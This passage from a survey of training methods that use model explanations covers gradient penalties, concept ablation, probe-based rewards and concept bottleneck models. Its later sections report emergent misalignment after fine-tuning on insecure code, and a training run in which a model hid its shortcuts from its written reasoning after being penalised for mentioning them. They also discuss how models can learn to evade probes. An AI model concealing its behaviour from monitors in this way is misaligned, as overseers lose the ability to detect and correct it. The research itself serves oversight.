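A builder can also keep the same training data and change how the learning algorithm uses it. In the wolf example, this meant penalising the weight on snow. A deep network has no single weight for snow, so researchers compute an explanation during training and use it to set a penalty or reward. Many changes to training help a little whatever they are based on, so a builder also needs to know whether the content of the explanation caused the improvement.

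### Penalties on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from marks that a person makes on the training examples. For each example, A is 1 for the inputs that should not matter and 0 for the others. The total loss is

prediction error + λ₁ · Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σ log p)² + λ₂ · Σ θ².

The inner sum in the middle term adds the logarithms of the probabilities p that the network gives to the classes. The derivative measures how fast this sum changes with an input x. Multiplying by A leaves only the marked inputs, and the outer sum runs over all inputs and examples. The last term is an ordinary penalty on the weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

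The formula shrinks gradients on irrelevant inputs but does not enlarge them on relevant ones. Even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the example is far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

For the wolf classifier, this is the penalised loss from the worked example, (w1 + w2 − 1)² + μ·w2². With μ = 1, a start at (0, 0) and a step size of 0.1, the snow weight rises to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.30 because snow helps to fit the labels. The penalty then outweighs the remaining error, so the snow weight falls while the shape weight keeps rising. After 50 steps, the weights are about (0.99, 0.01). If shape were marked instead of snow, the same training would produce a snow detector just as reliably.

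In this linear model, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so marking the snow in one of them would be enough, but in a deep network the gradient varies between inputs. Ross and colleagues tested how many marked images a network needs, using tiny coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules: whether the four corners matched, or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

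Their best-known test added a small grey square, as a decoy, to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant during training, the network scored about as well on the test images as the same network trained and tested on digits without squares (96%).

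The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, and here those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size. A value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much stronger penalty outweighed the labels and reduced the network's predictions to guesses.

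Someone who can mark the grey squares could instead paint over them before training. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people's marks may be imprecise, and a penalty still lets the network use a marked input when doing so fits the labels much better. Another version of their method needs no human marks. It trains a network, finds the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another network with a penalty on using those inputs, and repeats. On the digits, the second network ignored the squares, but a later one began to use them again. The procedure produces a group of models that reach their predictions in different ways, much like the Rashomon set that Biecek and Samek want to explain, and a person still has to choose among them.

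### Experts who correct explanations

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) turn this into a loop called explanatory interactive learning. The model picks an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation. An expert corrects the label or marks the parts of the explanation that are wrong, and training continues with the correction. The most interesting case is a correct prediction with a wrong explanation, because ordinary labelling can't correct the explanation.

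A builder can add the correction to training with a gradient penalty or with counterexamples. A counterexample is a copy of the training example with the same label but a random or different value for the irrelevant part. For the wolf classifier, it could be an artificial photograph with a wolf's shape and no snow, which would force the weights to (1, 0). The first version of ClArC changes data in a similar way. Counterexamples work with any kind of model, but a gradient penalty requires a differentiable one.

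An ordinary network scored 48% on pictures of clothing with decoy squares. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. A program simulated the expert and marked every square perfectly.

The main experiment was about a disease of sugar beet. The researchers placed discs cut from healthy and infected leaves on agar, a nutrient jelly, and took hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. A network told healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that the network relied on the agar to classify infected discs, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar of infected samples reflected light differently from that of healthy ones.

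A plant physiologist judged from the heatmaps that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers then simulated the rest of the interaction by marking everything outside the leaf in every image. They penalised gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The heatmaps shifted to the leaf, and often to the disease spots.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
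|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

A builder who looked only at the first row would reject the repair. The other rows are better evidence, but they come from edited pictures because the team had no images free of the problem, and they don't show how well the network would work in a field. The repair partly failed on ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely. They suggest that the leaf itself gives less information about the disease in ordinary colours, so the network had less to use in place of the background.

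Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a classifier on the horse photographs with the source tag. With the penalty, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some of this drop is expected, because the tag also helps the classifier on test photographs that carry it.

### Skin patches and the colour of digits

Penalising a gradient takes a lot of computation and more than doubles the memory needed, because the optimiser has to differentiate the gradient again. A gradient also treats each pixel separately, although a shortcut may consist of many pixels. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a different explanation, contextual decomposition. The builder chooses a group of pixels, and the method splits the numbers in every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ for everything else. At the output, β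 is the group's score. The penalty is the distance between this score and the value the builder wants, usually zero. For a wolf in snow and the weights (0.5, 0.5), β for snow is 0.5.

Their main test used a public collection of skin photographs. About half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch next to them, and none of the cancers did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. Nobody marked the patches by hand. A program divided each photograph into segments and selected those whose colour differed strongly from white people's skin. (On photographs of darker skin, the same rule might mark the skin itself.)

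The researchers measured AUC, the chance that the network scores a random cancer higher than a random harmless lesion. These are the results on test images without patches.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, all images | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty on the patches | 0.75 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty on the patches | 0.89 |

The new penalty did best, but it was only 0.01 better than leaving out the photographs with patches, and leaving them out needs no explanation method once someone knows about the patches. The gradient penalty did poorly partly because limited memory forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented them from trying many settings.

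The methods differed more when the shortcut and the intended feature were in the same place. Rieger and colleagues coloured each handwritten digit according to its class and inverted the colours in the test. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, worse than the 10% expected from guessing, and the gradient penalty did not help. A single pixel shows only colour, while a group of pixels can show a shape, so the researchers penalised the scores of single pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, though the network still misclassified most digits. Both penalties worked well with the decoy squares, which do not overlap with the digit.

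They also used the method to make a network rely more on an input. A model predicted whether defendants would commit another crime. Among those who did not reoffend, it wrongly labelled 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, because other inputs differ between the groups. Training the network to rely more on race in combination with the other inputs lowered them to 39% and 20% without reducing overall accuracy. Like the examples from Khani and Liang, this shows that deleting a sensitive input can be the wrong fix.

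Contextual decomposition needs a separate rule for each type of layer. According to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), this may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which now include nearly all large language models.

### Random hints for answering questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about pictures. These models often ignore the picture. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour and usually be right. Researchers test for this with VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

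Two methods, HINT and SCR, seemed to solve the problem by training the model to rely on the relevant parts of the picture. HINT uses maps of the regions that people consider important for a question. It uses gradients to measure how sensitive the model's answer is to each region, and penalises the model for ranking the regions differently from people. SCR identifies the important regions from written explanations. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten percentage points.

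In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with hints that made no sense. Some hints pointed to the regions people considered least important. Others were random, and some of the random ones changed on every pass through the data. The first two columns of results are for VQA-CP, and the last is for VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same.

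| Training | VQA-CP, training accuracy | VQA-CP, test accuracy | VQAv2, validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, people's hints | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| No hints, penalty for any answer on 1% of examples | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

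SCR showed the same pattern, with test accuracies between 49.1% and 49.2% for every kind of hint. The differences between good and bad hints were not statistically significant, and models trained on either kind mostly got the same questions right.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the hints worked by disturbing training, which made the model forget which answers were common. This helps only when different answers are common in the test. To check this idea, they trained the model without hints to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the examples. Test accuracy rose just as much as it had with the hints, as the last row of the table shows.

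Models trained with correct hints used a relevant region more often than models trained with other hints. But even then, the region that mattered most to the answer was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends the general approach by criticising the hints and the tests. Many questions concern objects missing from the visual information the model receives, so no hint could help with them. The usual way of matching hints to regions also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question in one dataset, when only 2.6 were relevant. These problems may well explain why correct hints did not help more, but they do not support the original explanation of the gains, because random hints produced them too.

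A builder who adds a penalty based on explanations should therefore also train a model with the same penalty on random regions. The experiment with coloured corners is close to such a control, because the network switched to the other rule when the researchers marked the corners. The skin experiment usefully compares the penalty with leaving out images, but this does not show how a penalty on random patches of skin would have affected the model.

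### X-SHIELD

Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2024) include a random control in *X-SHIELD*, which was published in a journal in June 2026. Their method does not need people to mark the pictures. It divides each picture into 64 squares, uses gradients to find the squares that matter least to the model, and replaces a small percentage of them with the picture's average colour. It then adds a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered pictures. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, summed in both directions.

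They trained two image classifiers on seven datasets. X-SHIELD was more accurate than ordinary training in 13 of the 14 comparisons, typically by about one percentage point. This comparison favours X-SHIELD somewhat, because in most cases they report the best of several hiding rates. Hiding random squares instead worked about as well. X-SHIELD did better in 7 of 12 comparisons and random hiding in 5, a difference that was not significant. As with the hints, most of the improvement seems to come from the disturbance rather than the explanation.

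Using explanations during training did affect the finished model's explanations. LIME's scores varied less between repeated runs and concentrated on fewer squares than after random hiding. X-SHIELD did worse on one measure, prescriptivity, which tests whether an explanation still describes the model on the nearest altered picture that gets a different label. EIN Presswire's *From opaque to accountable* (2026), a press release, describes the explanations as more prescriptive, which contradicts the statistical test in the paper. It also reports that X-SHIELD increased training time by about 31%.

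X-SHIELD is a poor tool against shortcuts because it uses the model's own feature importances to decide what to hide. Suppose the wolf classifier has reached weights of 0.2 for shape and 0.8 for snow. X-SHIELD would hide shape, which has the lower weight, and penalise the resulting change in the score, which is 0.2. The easiest way to reduce that penalty is to use shape even less.

### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

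Pixels are an awkward unit for a language model's faults. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) work on activations instead. They first use interpretability tools to find directions that correspond to concepts the model should not use. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activations and leave the training data as they are. For an activation a and a direction v of length 1, the network continues with

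a′ = a − (a · v)·v.

If a is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), a′ is (3, 0). In the wolf classifier, the same operation sets the snow input to zero in every photograph. Changing the snow weight then has no effect on the error, so training leaves that weight where it was, and the shape weight has to rise to 1 to fit the labels. If earlier training had already given snow a weight of 0.3, the weight would stay at 0.3. In this simple case, the method prevents the model from learning to use snow but does not undo what it has already learned.

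The main test was whether the method could reduce the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code. Removing the unwanted directions during fine-tuning cut the number of misaligned answers to a tenth, and the model still learned to write insecure code. The method also reduced reliance on misleading cues that were present in every fine-tuning example, where filtering out the affected examples would leave nothing to train on.

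Concept ablation does not always work. In an earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), Casademunt and her co-authors gave a model two multiple-choice questions at once and tried to train it to answer only one of them, which succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios. In another test, the method completely removed a correlation with gender. As with persona vectors, someone has to decide which concepts are unwanted. Concept ablation removes the unwanted direction during training, whereas the preventative steering that Anthropic tested with persona vectors adds it.

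### Reinforcement learning from feature rewards

Some goals are hard to express as a penalty because judging whether an output is good takes too much work. For instance, checking a long answer for false statements requires looking up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, use probes to do most of this checking. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model with 12 billion parameters.

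They needed labels first. Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. It also graded attempts to take back or correct false claims. The researchers then trained four probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Gemma answers a question. One probe finds the claims in the answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
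2. When a claim looks doubtful, Gemma considers it in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short passage that does so.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose weights never change, reads the passage. A probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that the passage resolves the problem. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.
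4. The reward is this probability multiplied by two scores, one for being legible and one for staying on the subject, which the original Gemma gives as a judge. Reinforcement learning makes passages with high rewards more likely.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because a correction needs the right fact. A model might therefore learn only to retract, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to aim for 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

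The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, not those of the model in training, so that Gemma can't earn rewards by changing its activations without writing anything better. Only the text of the passage can affect the probe's score. Computing rewards with the probes cost roughly $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064.

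The reported result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, meaning false claims in long answers. It describes the trained model together with the probes that monitor it while it writes, and has three parts:

- 10 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims without any help.
- 35 points come from inserting the passages into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer.
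- 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

The last part includes false claims that the user still sees. In one selected example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series, then added that it should check this and that he had won 7. The 58% reduction also depends on writing 32 versions of each passage and keeping the one that the probes rate highest, though the result was only slightly worse without this step. With the same monitoring and inserted passages, the untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31%, so the training accounts for roughly half of the effect.

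At the setting Prasad and colleagues used, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. Of the false claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The researchers checked samples by hand, but the same Gemini procedure produced the training labels and graded the results, so any systematic mistake by Gemini would affect both.

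They also looked for side effects. On ten standard tests, the trained model did about as well as the original, with the largest drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (from 69.2% to 67.2%). Because a model can avoid false claims by saying less, they counted the claims per answer. Without inserted passages, the number hardly changed (from 63.6 to 63.4), but with them it fell to 59.1. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs, which suggests that their general quality stayed the same. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made the rest of the answer break down.

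### Pirate speech and the decomposition of a gradient

In the February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire proposes a more ambitious plan called intentional design. Before each update, the builder would see what a training example is about to teach the model and choose which parts the model learns, whereas a reward acts on the whole output.

The essay illustrates this with a text that solves simple maths problems in the language of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder. For each of its directions, it computes

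average over tokens of f · (d · g),

where f is how active the direction is at a token, d is the direction itself, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations there. If f is 2 and d · g is −0.3, the token contributes −0.6. A negative number means that the loss would fall if the direction were stronger, so training tends to strengthen it. In the pirate text, the affected directions included some for maths and some for pirate speech. There were also some that nobody would think of, such as one for encouraging language and one for transitional phrases that begin with "So".

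Goodfire reports that removing the pirate direction from the gradient before each update fails, because the model learns to talk like a pirate in another way. To see how, let p be the strength of pirate speech along the labelled direction and q its strength along another, for a total of p + q. The training texts are all in pirate speech, so the loss is (p + q − 1)². Ordinary training from (0, 0) ends at p = 0.5 and q = 0.5. With all updates to p blocked, it ends at p = 0 and q = 1. The total is the same, but a tool that measures only p no longer detects the pirate speech.

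Concept ablation fine-tuning also uses a projection, but it worked in several tests. It changes the activations, while the failed method changes the gradient, but the difference in data probably matters more. A model can learn to write insecure code without the unwanted concept of general malice, just as it can classify the wolf photographs without detecting snow, but it cannot predict the next word of a pirate's speech without representing pirate speech in some way.

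Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid the problem by not working against what the data teach, but its essay does not describe them or give results for the pirate example. It acknowledges that a builder could solve this case by other means, such as generating the same solutions in plain English. The advantage of Goodfire's approach would be that the builder could choose what the model learns from each example without producing new data. Goodfire suggests that a language model with a set of written principles could eventually make these choices.

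### The dispute over training on explanations

Critics of this research object that an explanation becomes less reliable once training optimises against it. Suppose a builder penalises a model whenever a probe detects a false claim in its activations. The model can reduce the penalty by making fewer false claims or by representing them in a way that the probe does not detect, and gradient descent will lead to whichever change is easier. The pirate calculation is an example of the second change.

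Their other objection is that training on an explanation removes an independent check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed keeping interpretability as a kind of test set, which developers use to examine a model after training it by other means. A test set loses its value when someone trains on it. This happened in a mild form with the horse photographs, where Schramowski and colleagues penalised the network's gradients at the source tag, then used a heatmap to show that it no longer relied on the tag. The heatmap is weak evidence because training directly discouraged it from highlighting the tag. Their plant experiment avoids this problem by testing the network on images with replaced backgrounds. Rieger and colleagues avoid it by checking their skin classifier with a heatmap method that they had not used in training.

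Some evidence for the first objection comes from a different readable signal, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, in the everyday sense of the word, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts much less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose sharply. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise models' written reasoning. Written reasoning may be easier to change than activations, so the size of the effect should not be assumed to carry over to probes. But the training run shows that penalising a readable signal can make the signal less reliable while the behaviour continues.

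Goodfire accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way, and answers the first objection by running the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma. As evidence that training had not made the reward probes useless, it reports that they worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. This fits the design, since Gemma could not increase its reward by changing its activations. It could still learn to write passages that score well on the probe without being true. Prasad and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in a run of 360 steps, but they say that more optimisation might change that.

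The result also comes from a favourable case, because the facts were easy to check. The researchers could use web searches to find out whether Babe Ruth won 7 World Series or 12, and so test whether the probe still worked. A builder who used the same method against deception would usually have no such independent check. If the probe's output no longer matched the behaviour, the reward would keep rising and nothing would reveal the problem.

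Goodfire answers the second objection by saying that developers could use one set of tools for training and another for testing. A training tool has to use little compute because it runs at every step, and sparse autoencoders meet this requirement. Testing happens once before release, so developers can use slow and thorough methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model for a long time.

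Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. It also warns that the most successful current tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others too. Goodfire has more hope for tools that can express a wider range of findings, such as activation oracles. However, one tool of this kind, the natural language autoencoder, produces descriptions that contain many false claims. Tests with altered inputs would not depend on any of these tools, but someone must know which input to alter.

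## Comparisons of models built to be explainable

A builder can rely less on separate explanation tools by choosing an explainable-by-design model, whose workings people can read directly. Making a model readable means restricting what training can produce, which may lower accuracy or require more computation or labelling. The restriction is worthwhile only if it lets the builder do something that was impossible with an ordinary model.

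### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that builders should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She usually uses "interpretable model" to mean one with a constrained form, such as a short list of rules. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases.

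An explanation may match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph are nearly identical.

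Many people accept these problems because they assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions. A model with three rules about age and number of past crimes predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error.

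Rudin's main evidence that readability can raise accuracy comes from her work on predicting failures in New York's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting these improved the predictions much more. In Scallan's interview with her, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that her first black box recommended repairs that made no sense, and that the power company's engineers could help once she showed them simple models. This was a use of explanations during design, like the discovery of the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. However, the evidence is one participant's account of a single project, and no second team cleaned the same data without readable models for comparison.

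### The Rashomon set

Rudin explains the accuracy of simple models with the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well. If this set is large, it probably includes some simple models. She and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, noise in the data helps simple models perform as well as complex ones, because it makes the two statistically harder to tell apart. Loan decisions, criminal risk and many medical predictions involve this kind of noise.

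The wolf classifier's Rashomon set is easy to calculate. Suppose a builder accepts any model with a squared error of at most 0.01. On the original photographs, the error is (w1 + w2 − 1)², so the set contains every pair of weights with a sum between 0.9 and 1.1. It includes (1, 0), which gives snow no weight, and (0, 1), which gives shape no weight, so neither input is necessary for a good fit. If half of the photographs show an animal against the "wrong" background, the average error becomes (w1 − 1)² + w2², and the set shrinks to a circle of radius 0.1 around (1, 0). Shape is now necessary for a good fit, and no model in the set gives snow a weight of more than 0.1.

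Looking at the whole set therefore helps a builder avoid judging a variable's importance from one model. The variable may be important in the model that training happened to produce and unimportant in another that is just as good. Rudin suggests finding out which variables matter to all good models, to some or to none. A builder can also search the set for a model that meets an extra requirement, such as fairness. But simplicity is not enough to choose the right wolf classifier, because (0, 1) is as simple as (1, 0) and fits the original photographs equally well.

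Biecek and Samek object to calling linear models and decision trees transparent, and add that real applications often have hundreds or thousands of variables. Rudin would probably agree that models of that size are hard to read. She describes interpretability as a spectrum, often measures it by how few parts a model has, and cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Biecek and Samek also warn that a readable model can be wrong, and the wolf classifier shows that this applies to small models too.

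### Concept bottleneck models

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, because nobody can write a short rule about pixels that recognises a bird. A concept bottleneck model therefore predicts named concepts from the image, then predicts the label from the concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) turns ordinary networks into such models by resizing one layer to output one number per concept and adding a loss that compares each number with a human label for that concept.

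They used two collections. One had 36,369 examples of knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model had to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts of the model in three ways:

- **Independent:** the concept part learns from images and the label part from the human concept labels. They work together only after training.
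- **Sequential:** the concept part learns first, and the label part then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets training bend the concepts to suit the label.

| Training | Knee X-rays, root mean square error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
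| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with only a quarter of the data. This task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues also call the bird results comparable, which seems generous for the two versions that misclassified about 24% of the images.

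In return, people can correct a concept by hand. If the model mistakes a flaw in the X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can change the bone spur score, and the label part recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the human labels and found that correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version did best when all ten were corrected, because its label part was trained on human labels. When the researchers set λ too low, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the model's "bone spur" score no longer matched quite what a radiologist means by the term.

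An ordinary network does not offer the same control over individual concepts as a bottleneck model. Probes predict the bird concepts from the ordinary network's activations with 9% error, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. Even an accurate probe does not show how to change one concept without changing others.

Builders can also use the concepts to locate a fault. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, points out that a model may give a wrong answer because it misjudged a concept or because it inferred the wrong label from correct concepts. A builder who finds that the model misses bone spurs can collect more X-rays of bone spurs instead of retraining the whole model on more of the same data.

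Koh and colleagues also tested whether the architecture reduces reliance on shortcuts. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, with one kind of background for each species, then changed the pairings in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent bottlenecks. The background is less useful for predicting a feature such as black wings, because several species share that feature and it therefore appears against several backgrounds.

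This protection depends on the concepts. If every wolf in the photographs stands in snow, a concept such as "wolf's muzzle" is as closely correlated with snow as the label "wolf" is. The concept part of the model could then learn to output "muzzle" when it detects snow, and testing on held-back photographs from the same collection would not reveal the error. The builder can see how the model gets from concepts to a label, but not how it gets from pixels to concepts.

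### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from blackbirds, and one of its concepts is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the concept should not help. But if the score is usually 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for blackbirds, the label part can learn to predict "crow" when the score is above 0.9. The model then appears to recognise crows by their black wings, which cannot be the real reason.

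Correcting scores by hand also stops working. If a blackbird in the shade gets a score of 0.4, an expert may reasonably change it to 1, and the model will then output "crow".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label y that a continuous score ĉ provides beyond the yes-or-no concept c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

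where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, knowing that the wings are black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact score removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards scores that help to predict the label. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that scores leak even when the concepts are unrelated to the task, and that leakage grows as more random concepts are added. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a geometric reason. The scores are a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the data's structure regardless of how those dimensions are labeled.

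Leakage does not reduce accuracy, so measuring accuracy on a test set will not detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least correlated with the label. A simple classifier trained only on the model's scores for these concepts should predict the label poorly. If it does better than one trained on human annotations of the same concepts, the scores are leaking. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate measures of leaked information about the label and about other concepts.

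Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the crow example from working, but may lower accuracy. Knab and colleagues explain that a bottleneck relies on the concepts containing everything in the image that matters for the label. When a concept is missing, its information either is lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks. Builders can recover accuracy by adding concepts or by making the part that predicts the label more complex, but both make the model harder to read. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view of leakage, and notes that restricting a model to its bottleneck can substantially reduce its accuracy.

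Published accuracies for bottleneck models are therefore hard to interpret. A model that is nearly as accurate as a black box may have good concepts, or its values may not represent the concepts they are named after.

### Concepts that a network has already learned

People or language models usually choose the concepts before training, and may choose badly. For a collection of skin photographs, one automatically generated list included "warm to the touch". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead take the concepts from an ordinary network that has already learned the task. The researchers, from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, proceed as follows:

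1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard directions that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, sees ten images that activate a direction strongly and ten that do not, and writes a name for it.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the concept is present in about 1,000 images.
4. A new layer on top of the original network learns to predict these marks, and a linear classifier learns to predict the label from the new layer.

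The new layer is necessary because a direction's name is only a guess about what the direction does. Training on GPT-4.1's marks makes the concept score match the name more closely, but it also copies GPT-4.1's mistakes.

To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues compare models that use equally few concepts per decision. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. They count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the count is three. The accuracies below are for models that need an average of five concepts per decision.

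| Images | Original network | Best earlier bottleneck | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The method loses three to seven percentage points compared with the original network, which is at most about half the loss of the best earlier bottleneck. Naming and marking a concept costs about $0.16, so the 278 bird concepts cost roughly $44 and the 2,648 ImageNet concepts roughly $424.

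De Santis and colleagues also tested for leakage by replacing the concept names with random words. VLG-CBM, an earlier method, was almost as accurate as the black box even with random words and only one or two concepts per decision. It had marked each concept only in images of the classes that concept was meant for, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the class. With the new method, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when a decision used three to five of them, but the difference mostly disappeared with ten or more. Even at the stricter settings, random words did much better than guessing, so some of the accuracy in the table probably still comes from leakage.

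This design lets builders see concepts that nobody thought to ask about. A list written by experts on wolves would not include snow, but a sparse autoencoder trained on a classifier that relies on snow might well find it. Builders can also test a concept's role by changing its score. In one misclassified skin photograph, setting the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero corrected the answer. However, such tests explain the new model rather than the original network. The new model's last two layers learned from GPT-4.1's marks and the true labels, not from the original network's decisions, so the two models may reach the same answer for different reasons.

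### Language models with most weights at zero

A list of concepts is harder to write for a language model, because the model has to predict any kind of text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead restricted the connections inside the network. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. A neuron with only a few connections is less able to do several jobs.

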